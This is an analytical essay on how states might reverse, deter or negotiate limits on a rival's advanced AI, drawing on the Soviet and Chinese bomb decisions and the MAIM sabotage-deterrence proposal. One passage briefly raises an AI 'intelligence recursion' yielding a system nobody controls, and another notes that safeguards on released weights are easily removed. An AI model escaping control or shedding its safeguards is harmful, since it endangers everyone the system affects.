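# Arms control and deterrence when a rival already has advanced AI

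## What it means for a rival to hold an AI capability

Deterrence and arms control are the two main ways states live with weapons that a rival already has. Deterrence discourages an act by threatening punishment or making the act unlikely to succeed. Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use. Strategists developed both ideas for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and researchers and governments are now trying to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI).

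Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, as dual-use by default, because the same general skills that make them useful to a business can help someone mount a cyber, chemical or biological attack. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is further off. Some writers expect it would let its owner dominate every other state.

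A state whose rival has a powerful AI system can attempt reversal, which means removing or disabling the capability by force, sabotage, pressure or bargain. The alternative is acceptance, which means treating the capability as a fact and managing its use through deterrence, defence or agreed limits. The state's options depend a good deal on what the rival has. Unlike a missile, which is a single object in one place, an AI capability has four components, and an attack or a treaty affects them very differently.

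### The four components

| Component | Can others copy it? | Can the holder hide it? | Can an attacker destroy it? | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Yes, like any file | Yes | Only by finding every copy | No |
| Compute (the chips and power that run and improve models) | No; others must buy or build their own | Large sites, hardly | Yes, but the holder can rebuild | In part, by cutting off new chips |
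| Know-how to train another model | Yes, through hiring, espionage or publication | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Forces organised to use AI | Slowly, by imitation | In part | Yes, in war | Only with the holder's consent |

Training produces the weights, which embody most of what the developer paid for. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief with a copy of the weights would still need only the model's architecture, which is the structure that existed before training began, and enough compute for inference, which means running the finished model. The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the company, and the thief might work it out from the weights anyway. RAND compared the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with a cost of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words).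 Those prices are old, but they give a sense of how much a thief saves.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so a careful company has a fair chance of noticing the file as it leaves, though it would fit on a few ordinary disks. Developers keep weights mostly in data centres, but sometimes also on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) judged that AI companies could not then prevent theft by a well-resourced state, but the thief must also be skilled enough to use and improve the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals have permanent access to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible, and adds that users can remove a model's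 safeguards fairly easily.

Compute is the component that most resembles a conventional military target. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) says AWS reported direct drone hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage from a near miss in Bahrain, and warned customers of a long recovery. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new*, described outages in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, and said observers believed these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. An attacker can stop the chips from running without reaching the server halls, by destroying the cooling units outside.

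The effect of such a strike on a model depends on where else its weights are stored. CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* reported that Amazon told its customers to keep moving their work to other locations, which is possible for software but not for burnt chips. The distance between locations matters because simultaneous damage to several sites defeated standard backup arrangements, as *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains. A developer that also keeps the weights on a disk in another country loses none of the model when the building burns.

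A state that loses chips in a strike can still hold the model, but it loses the capacity to run it at scale. If one running copy occupies 8 chips, a state with 80,000 chips can run 10,000 copies at once. A strike that destroys nine-tenths of the chips leaves 1,000 copies, each as capable as before. The strike may change very little for a task that a single copy can finish, such as finding one flaw in one piece of software, but it changes a great deal for work that needs thousands of copies at once, or for the experiments that lead to a better model. Lamberth and Scharre call compute a far weaker point of control once a model exists, because inference takes so much less of it than training. They are right about possessing a model, but less so about using it at scale.

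The loss is also temporary. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulated strikes on each country's compute and estimated delays of roughly one to five years. The defender builds new sites, concentrates its surviving chips in its leading laboratory and keeps finding more efficient methods. The estimate depends on forecasts of chip supply and software progress, so it is rough at best. Most American and Chinese data centres would also be harder to attack than AWS's Gulf sites because they will be on home soil, which, as Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* observes, protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

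A rival that loses its files and buildings still has its know-how. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about algorithmic progress, which is not stored in any one cluster of chips. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute anyone needs to match an earlier result. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a result that once took 16,000 chips takes 1,000 three years later. They also report that an open equivalent of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, came out 14 months after the original. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which slows the growth of Chinese compute but does not take away engineers' knowledge of how to train models.

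The fourth component is organisation, meaning the staff, procedures, networks and weapons that turn a model's output into military effect. Kahn cites press reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during its strikes on Iran. Building such an organisation takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who draw on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to doubt that AI advances will quickly produce military dominance. If Ding and Dafoe are right, the measured gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to the gap between the two militaries. This component is also hard for outsiders to assess, because a weapon with advanced software may look the same as one without it. States are reluctant to give it up. Lamberth and Scharre think a weapon is sometimes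 easier to ban before armed forces rely on it.

### Belfield's three responses, before and after deployment

In 2022 the AI-governance researcher Haydn Belfield identified three possible responses for a state that has strong evidence, with a probability above 75%, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years.

Acquiescence means letting the rival go ahead. It avoids a conflict, but it leaves one state to decide alone how safe the system is, what it is for and perhaps whose values prevail for a long time. Belfield thought great powers were unlikely to choose it, though he noted that the United States did not attack when the Soviet Union acquired atomic and then thermonuclear weapons.

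Coercion ranges from sanctions through espionage and cyber sabotage to air strikes. At its most extreme it becomes preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Belfield's running example was Iran's nuclear programme, against which other states used sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm and threats of bombing. Stuxnet wrecked a significant share of Iran's centrifuges and delayed the programme without ending it. Coercion is attractive because it needs no one's consent, but Belfield expected it mostly to delay a rival. After each failure, the coercing state is tempted to try something harsher.

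That left agreement before deployment, which he called the least bad of the three. He imagined an agreement with two main clauses. The first would bar deployment until the developer could prove that the system is aligned (that it does what its makers intend), and in the second, major states would agree on how it may be used. Medical research would be easy to agree on, and research with military applications much harder. He argued for agreement mainly by pointing to the defects of the alternatives, and he conceded that he did not know whether a state could ever reassure its rivals that it was keeping its word. If the leader did sign, the reason would probably be fear, since rivals who expect to be dominated have every reason to combine against the leader while they still can.

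For clarity, Belfield assumed that a single system would arrive suddenly, that states would control its development, and that they would have good intelligence about a rival's progress. He also assumed that deployment was still in the future, and he defined deployment broadly enough to include starting a training run likely to produce advanced AI. The assumption about deployment still holds for superintelligence, but not for the frontier models that companies sell and armed forces use in 2026.

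Once a rival has an advanced AI capability, each possible response to it changes. Before the AI is deployed, a state can use coercion to interrupt the project. After deployment, it has to find every copy of the model file, and the rival can use any surviving copies to help it respond. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, also targets projects that are still under way.

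Once a rival is running an advanced AI system, an arms control agreement can no longer include the simplest term, a promise not to build it. The parties can still bargain over how many copies run, what they do and which successors anyone may train. But Belfield's assurances, such as advance notice of large training runs or a switch that lets two states jointly block a run, suit training because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A state that claims to have deleted its model's weights has no comparable way to prove that no copy remains. The leading state may also become less afraid of a coalition against it if the system gives it the advantage its rivals feared.

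Once a rival has an AI capability, acquiescence means accepting that it exists and planning for it, rather than deciding to wait. But the state can now observe some of what the rival's system does, where before it had to guess.

### Deterrence, stability and arms control

Discussions of acceptance borrow terms from the nuclear age. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre write that early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities for fear that Britain would answer in kind. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for example by placing missile defences around a data centre. Both forms leave the rival's capability intact and aim to influence the decision to use it. Punishment also requires the victim to know who was responsible.

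Whether deterrence lasts depends on the pressures each side feels. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. For example, two states can both wait if their missile submarines would survive any surprise attack, because each has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to build more or faster. For example, if one state limits its missile defences, the other has less need for extra missiles to get through them.

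The missile-defence example also shows that denial can undermine stability. A rival may see a shield that its owner considers purely protective as preparation for a first strike, because the shield would weaken the rival's retaliation. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a University of Maryland paper, traces modern arms control to that worry. Some American strategists had objected that the choices a superpower makes to protect itself, even when they seem rational to it, could drive arms races and make crises worse.

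Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the standard definition of arms control in 1961. In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they start from the premise that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms control in this sense covers any military cooperation that serves those ends, and it differs from disarmament. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, allows that the level of armament may not fall at all. New START, for example, capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals but left them large.

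Some of this cooperation, such as confidence-building measures, does not limit weapons. These measures are steps, usually non-binding, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. One example is the direct line between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in 1963.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, each superpower relied on its own intelligence to watch the other's forces. Verification differs from enforcement, which penalizes violations once they are found. Inspectors see more than satellites do, but states are reluctant to admit them because inspections may expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could also pass an inspection and then install a banned version of its software after the inspectors leave, far faster than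 it could build a missile.

The United States had to decide how to deal with a rival's new weapon after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 and again around the Chinese test of 1964. A state whose rival has working AI faces the same four questions, and must answer them separately for the weights, the compute, the know-how and the forces. Can it reverse the capability, with consequences it would accept? If not, can it deter the rival from using what it has? Can the two sides agree to limit the capability or its use? And can each side verify that the other is complying?

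## How the United States came to accept the Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and China tested its first on 16 October 1964. Some American officials wanted to use force against each rival while it was still weak, but the president declined in both cases. Some of the reasons were specific to the time, such as an approaching election, but others apply to any state deciding whether to attack a rival's programme.

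### Preventive war and the Soviet bomb

In the late 1940s American planners expected a war with the Soviet Union to be total. No defence could stop every bomber, and a single bomber could now destroy a city. Some officers concluded that the safest course was to destroy the enemy's bombers, and the industry behind them, before they could attack. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces this idea through war plans, official reports and speeches. The idea's supporters often expressed it cryptically, because Americans liked to think that their country never struck first.

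Advocates of preventive war justified it by widening the meaning of aggression. General Orvil Anderson, the main writer of an official report on the bombing of Japan, argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America. A board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini made much the same case in December 1947. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, sent the board's report to President Truman with brackets around the passages on preventive war and told him the choice was a political one for him to make.

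The Soviet test made the argument more urgent. In 1950, Time's *Background For War* summarised the supporters' case that American superiority would never again be so great. The United States would probably keep building more bombs than the Soviet Union, but this was little comfort if a couple of hundred Soviet bombs could destroy the centres of American industry.

Political scientists now explain such reasoning by a commitment problem, which James Fearon set out in 1995. A rising state may promise not to use its future strength because it would rather avoid a war. But nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong, and its rival knows this. Suppose the stronger state could secure 60% of a disputed territory by fighting now, after accounting for its losses, and the weaker state offers it 70%. The stronger state should accept if the offer will last. If the weaker state will be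 able to cut that share to 40% in five years, the stronger state may prefer to fight now, even though a binding promise would have spared both of them the war.

*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, expressed the same worry. It presumed that for some time Soviet leaders would accept an agreement only if they expected to gain more by cheating than the West would gain from it. It also said that effective control of atomic energy would require the Soviet Union to open up to outsiders so much that its system would already have begun to change.

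Supporters of preventive war never had a convincing plan for winning it. In 1949, a few months before the Soviet test, the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen it. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe, and a long war there was a poor way to protect America's allies. Gentile points out that the report also described atomic bombing as the only way to do serious damage quickly, so supporters of striking first could still cite it.

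American officials also never settled what would justify an attack. Soviet leaders predicted the defeat of capitalism, but that was only talk. A successful atomic test was more alarming, but the United States had carried out tests too. Truman opposed preventive war, later writing in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Anderson openly recommended it in 1950, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, made a similar appeal in a speech that August, and neither proposal became policy.

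NSC 68, a National Security Council paper, considered four courses: continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a faster build-up of Western strength. It recommended the build-up, although it projected that the Soviet Union would be capable of a very heavy surprise atomic attack within four or five years. It also said the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to force the Soviet Union into an agreement, which ruled out threats as well as war as a way to reverse the Soviet Union's atomic progress.

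Gentile thinks that planners in the 1940s cared more about winning a war than about deterring one, and that describing the American response to the Soviet bomb as a decision to rely on deterrence reads later ideas into that period. If he is right, the United States accepted the Soviet bomb before working out how to live with it.

### Whether to attack China's programme

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. By the time John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, American intelligence expected a Chinese test within a few years. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed discussions of preventive action as mere talk. But *Whether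 to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that officials drew up plans for air attacks and looked into commando raids.

The Joint Chiefs set out the options in an April 1963 study, which is collected in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). The immediate aim was to make China accept a treaty banning nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure through blockade, sabotage and air strikes to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs were not enthusiastic. Even if force made China sign, they saw no guarantee that it would comply, and an American attack might bring retaliation and a wider war. They thought the prospects would be much better if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

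Kennedy had some reason to hope for Soviet help, because Moscow had stopped assisting the Chinese programme and was quarrelling bitterly with Beijing. In July 1963 he sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban and to explore whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military action. At least one Pentagon official had military action in mind, and had written a paper that ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

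Khrushchev would not discuss working with the United States to stop China from getting the bomb. He told Harriman that a bomb would make China "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson add that he could hardly have plotted with Washington against another communist state while competing with Mao for the loyalty of communists in other countries.

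The remaining options had practical problems. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Taiwan's government offered commandos. When Chiang Ching-kuo, the president's son, visited Washington in September 1963, Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the plant at Baotou without being shot down. Kennedy wanted to avoid another failure like the 1961 landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba.

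While others planned attacks, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, asked how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. His October 1963 study relied on what he called an asymmetry. American forces could devastate China, but China could not do the same to the United States, so a Chinese leader who used nuclear weapons first would invite the destruction of his own country. Johnson thought that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this imbalance, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He expected China to continue much as before, with border probes and support for revolutionaries.

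According to the study, China wanted the bomb for its "direct military value" as a deterrent against attack (quoted by the National Security Archive). Johnson worried more about the bomb's political effects. China's neighbours might lose confidence in American protection and either seek terms with Beijing or build bombs themselves. He thought the United States could deal with both dangers by reassuring its allies and keeping enough conventional forces in the region to answer small attacks.

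In April 1964 Johnson finished a second study, on the use of force. He acknowledged that destroying China's nuclear facilities would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But he estimated that a strike would delay China by only about four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An unprovoked attack would also be hard to justify abroad, particularly after American officials had spent two years telling Asian audiences that a Chinese bomb would not matter much.

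Johnson also warned that American intelligence might not have found every target, and analysts had in fact misjudged China's program. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, and they mistook the Baotou plant for the site of the reactor that would produce it. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. The analysts thought Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. Commandos who destroyed Baotou would have left Lanzhou running. On 26 August, a week after Chinese workers had assembled the first test device, the CIA's analysts still expected no test before the end of the year.

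On 15 September 1964, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, agreed with his senior advisers that it was better to let China's first nuclear test happen than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The advisers left open an attack on China's nuclear sites if fighting broke out for some other reason, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. Ten days later, Bundy asked the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower.

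How much Robert Johnson's studies affected the outcome is unclear. The president received a short summary of them in his evening reading, but there is no sign that he saw the full study on the use of force. The election was weeks away, he was campaigning as the candidate of peace, and he was anxious to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Those motives alone might have kept him from ordering an attack. The studies did give cautious officials an argument against attacking, and one member of Bundy's staff concluded from them that there was less reason to do so.

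After the test, George Rathjens, an official at the American arms control agency, disputed the studies. He argued that the asymmetry was less reassuring than it looked, because the United States would suffer more than China from the loss of its two or three largest cities. He also thought that Johnson had undervalued the effect of a strike on other states that might seek nuclear weapons. India did test a nuclear device in 1974. With hindsight that the officials of 1964 lacked, Burr and Richelson nevertheless judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not use its bomb to attack its neighbours as Kennedy had feared.

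### What strikes have achieved elsewhere

Before 2025 Israel had bombed reactors in two countries, neither of which had nuclear weapons. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating, but Iraq still had its scientists. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret and much more determined weapons programme, based on enriched uranium, which had made considerable progress by the 1991 Gulf War. Robert Johnson had expected China to react to a strike in roughly the same way.

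Syria offers a stronger case than Iraq for attacking early. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and Syria did not retaliate. No replacement is known, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made building one difficult. Because Syria depended on foreign help, it may also have been less able than Iraq to rebuild.

Iran had a far larger programme, with trained staff and buried sites. Israel and then the United States bombed it in June 2025. An early, leaked American intelligence assessment estimated that the bombing had set the programme back a few months. In July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. International inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and after the bombing they could not verify where it was. The United States was striking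 Iran again by March 2026.

North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, and no state has attacked its nuclear sites since. Its nuclear weapons are an obvious reason, but not the only one. When the United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994, it was already deterred in part by the prospect of a war that would devastate Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Governments are also more likely to attack where they expect little resistance. The absence of attacks therefore suggests, but does not prove, that nuclear weapons deter them.

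An invented example shows why delay and retaliation matter so much. Suppose that a rival's weapon will be dangerous for 20 years, and that a state values avoiding the whole danger at 100. If the danger is the same every year, each year counts for 5. A strike has a 60% chance of success, and success buys 3 years:

0.6 × 3 × 5 = 9

If the harm from the strike in casualties, lost support abroad and the risk of a wider war comes to 30, the state ends up 21 worse off. A successful strike would have to gain the state 10 years for it to break even.

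If the rival is already armed and has a 20% chance of retaliating and causing damage of 200, the expected loss from a strike rises by 0.2 × 200 = 40, from 30 to 70. The strike would then not be worthwhile, because its value would be only 60 even if success removed the danger for all 20 years. The same strike would have been worthwhile against the unarmed rival, where the expected loss was 30 because the calculation did not include retaliation.

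A state that fears the weapon more may reach a different result. If it sets the whole danger at 1,000, a 60% chance of 3 years' delay is worth 90, and it would strike even an armed rival. Much of the American debate over China was about how large the danger was. Kennedy's circle called it "intolerable" and Robert Johnson thought it manageable, so they could agree about the likely delay and still disagree about attacking. The calculation also assumes that the strike leaves the later danger unchanged. The delay is worth less if the rival responds as Iraq did, and more if the state can use the three years to build defences.

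### What acceptance consisted of

Even as it came to accept the Soviet bomb, the United States enlarged its nuclear and conventional forces after 1949 and committed itself to defending Western Europe through NATO, the alliance founded that year. The larger forces made retaliation more believable, and the alliance made clear to Moscow which attacks would provoke it. The alliance also gave West Germany and others less reason to build their own bombs.

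The United States treated China in a similar way. Within hours of China's first nuclear test, President Johnson repeated America's defence commitments in Asia and played down the danger. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's president, demanded an attack on the nuclear sites, and the United States assured him that its forces would deter Beijing. It also launched more reconnaissance satellites over China. It had stopped trying to remove China's nuclear capability, but it used trade controls to slow the programme by keeping out advanced equipment. Pentagon officials later used the prospect of Chinese missiles to justify missile defences, so the American response also included deterrence by denial.

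China made its bomb somewhat easier to accept by promising, on the day of the test, never to use nuclear weapons first. Nobody could verify that promise, and the United States did not rely on it, but it fit Robert Johnson's view of China as a cautious nuclear power.

The United States then turned its attention to the countries that might build the bomb next. A committee that President Johnson appointed after the Chinese test considered attacking China's nuclear facilities, rejected the idea and called for an international treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also suggested bringing China into arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and barred other members from acquiring the bomb. China did not join until 1992.

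Talks with the rivals came slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting missiles and missile defences in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test. President Nixon visited Beijing the same year. Burr and Richelson suggest that China's bomb may have sped up the improvement in relations, because Nixon thought the bomb made a new approach necessary.

Attacking remained an option in the meantime. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, still considered China's nuclear facilities worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. The following year navy officials proposed sinking the first Chinese missile submarine on its maiden voyage. In August 1969, during fighting on the border, the Soviet Union threatened action against China's nuclear forces, six years after Khrushchev had dismissed the danger.

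### How far the cases apply to AI

An AI capability is easier to hide and duplicate than a uranium plant. If American bombers had destroyed the plant at Lanzhou, China would have needed years to rebuild it, and that delay was the only benefit Robert Johnson could offer for a strike. A model's weights don't need rebuilding if a copy survives. Destroying chips can still gain time, and the LessWrong simulation's estimate of one to five years is close to Johnson's figure for China. But for a task that one surviving copy can perform, the delay may be almost zero instead of the 3 years in the invented example.

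A nuclear test also reveals a new capability to other governments in a way that no event in AI development does. American sensors detected the Chinese explosion at once, and within days an analysis of the debris showed that the bomb contained uranium. From then on every government knew that China had a working weapon, and the United States could base its policy on that fact. An AI developer may keep its best model private, or improve a public one without announcing it. A rival might therefore plan a preventive attack without realising that it was too late, or accept one level of capability and later discover that the developer had another.

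Before a first test, the difference between assessing a rival's bomb program and assessing its AI is smaller than it seems. In August 1964, despite satellites and spy planes, the CIA was wrong about the fuel for China's first bomb, the main plant and the date of the test. AI is easier to assess in one way, because companies sell many of their models and a foreign government can try those itself. But AI has no single event like the Chinese test, which ended the guessing about China's bomb.

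The hardest difference to allow for is the uncertainty about AI's military value. By 1964 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city, and the argument was about how China would behave once it had one. With AI, governments have to guess both what the weapon can do and how its owner will behave. In the invented example, they might reasonably put the danger at 100 or at 1,000, and whether a strike looks foolish or necessary depends largely on which figure they choose.

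Robert Johnson's case for tolerating the Chinese bomb also depended on America's ability to destroy China in return, which the bomb left intact. The frontier models of 2026 have not taken that ability away from any nuclear power, so his reasoning applies to them fairly well. It would not apply to a superintelligence that could disarm its owner's rivals or shield its owner from retaliation. A state that believed its rival was close to building one would have a much stronger motive to act before it was finished.

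## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into dominance. It would sabotage the rival's project first, and if every state expected that response, none would make the attempt. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

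The American officials who planned air raids on China's nuclear plants in 1963 expected to have to carry them out. MAIM is meant to deter states by threat alone, but the threat works only if states prepare to carry it out.

### From fear of dominance to sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, argues that a large gap between two states' AI systems would frighten the weaker state more than an ordinary military disadvantage. A state with sole access to AI scientists better than any human could keep inventing weapons faster than others could respond, and it might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

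In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a gap will open, since China was only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could widen suddenly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, a rival six months behind would be behind by the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress. A recursion could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would threaten the developer's allies as much as its enemies.

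States could act on these fears today. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could correct these weaknesses, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that this would greatly delay it and make it much less competitive.

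The sabotage would escalate in steps. States would begin with espionage, which they already conduct, to learn how far a project had advanced. They could then covertly degrade its training runs, launch open cyberattacks on it and, as a last resort, strike data centres or their power supply. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney lists more extreme measures, up to nuclear weapons, and thinks states are much less likely to take the severe steps than the mild ones. The milder steps are meant to warn the target and leave time for a settlement.

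The MAIM proposal also includes measures to keep these threats from causing a war by accident. States would explain which AI activities they regard as threatening and how they might respond, and they would keep talking as the technology changed. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would not fortify them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also develop ways to check where chips are and how they are used, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a consumer service. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept such checks only under pressure, so they want deterrence to come first and verified agreements to grow out of it. They hope MAIM will hold for "some years" while that happens.

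Wildeford and Delaney think the comparison with MAD is misleading. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to make devastating retaliation almost certain. AI progress has no such clear moment, outsiders may not see it, and sabotage may fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards, because MAIM relies on sabotaging a project before the danger arrives, not on retaliating afterward. They add that the fear of sabotage can discourage even a developer that would never learn who was responsible.

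Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair but discouraging, because the threats failed and the United States ended up bombing Iran. If MAIM worked the same way, states would have to carry out a good deal of sabotage and repeat it whenever the rival rebuilt.

### Telling a dangerous project from a harmless one

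A state that intends to sabotage dangerous projects has to recognise them. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had an unmatched advantage.

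False alarms can outnumber correct warnings even when intelligence is good. Suppose that over several years a state's agencies examine 200 large AI projects, of which 1 in 20, or 10, are dangerous. The agencies flag 90% of the dangerous projects and only 10% of the harmless ones:

0.9 × 10 = 9 dangerous projects flagged

0.1 × 190 = 19 harmless projects flagged

Of the 28 flagged projects, 9 (about 32%) are dangerous. If the state sabotaged all 28, it would be wrong about two times in three, even though its agencies judge nine projects in ten correctly. Most of the alarms are false because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones.

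The state might attack anyway. If it considers missing a dangerous project ten times as bad as sabotaging a harmless one, it should attack whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, and 32% is well above that. Arnold similarly argues that even retaliation may look acceptable when a missed warning could mean permanent domination by a rival.

A second check of the 28 flagged projects, as accurate as the first, would flag about 8 dangerous projects and 2 harmless ones again. About 81% of the projects flagged twice would be dangerous, but the two checks together would miss about 2 of the 10 dangerous projects instead of 1. The second check works only if it relies on different evidence from the first. Satellite images of a data centre and records of chip purchases might mislead analysts in the same way, because both show how much compute a rival has but not what it is for.

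Arnold gives several reasons to expect real intelligence about a rival's AI projects to be worse than in this example. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but an important advance may come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. At least a dozen American companies develop frontier models, often at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. A state can also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

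Better spying would also cause trouble, because an agent with enough access to judge a rival's model may be able to steal it. Arnold expects such thefts to raise tensions. By contrast, a commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article wrote that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap that makes a rival's project frightening. Both may be right, because a theft could narrow the gap and would probably still infuriate the victim.

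Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that the race to superintelligence would leave states guessing with or without MAIM, and they propose transparency measures to reduce the guessing. They are right that the problem would exist anyway, but a state that has publicly threatened to sabotage dangerous projects has an extra reason to act on a weak suspicion, because its next threat will be less believable if it does nothing. Arnold also points out that some of the verification methods the paper relies on do not yet exist, and may not exist until a rival has passed the critical stages.

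### Deciding when to act

Even with perfect information about a rival's project, a state would have to decide how much progress is too much. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned that this uncertainty would make MAIM unstable. Each side would study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeated this warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). Delaney adds that the leader could exploit the uncertainty by expanding its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single increase seemed worth a war.

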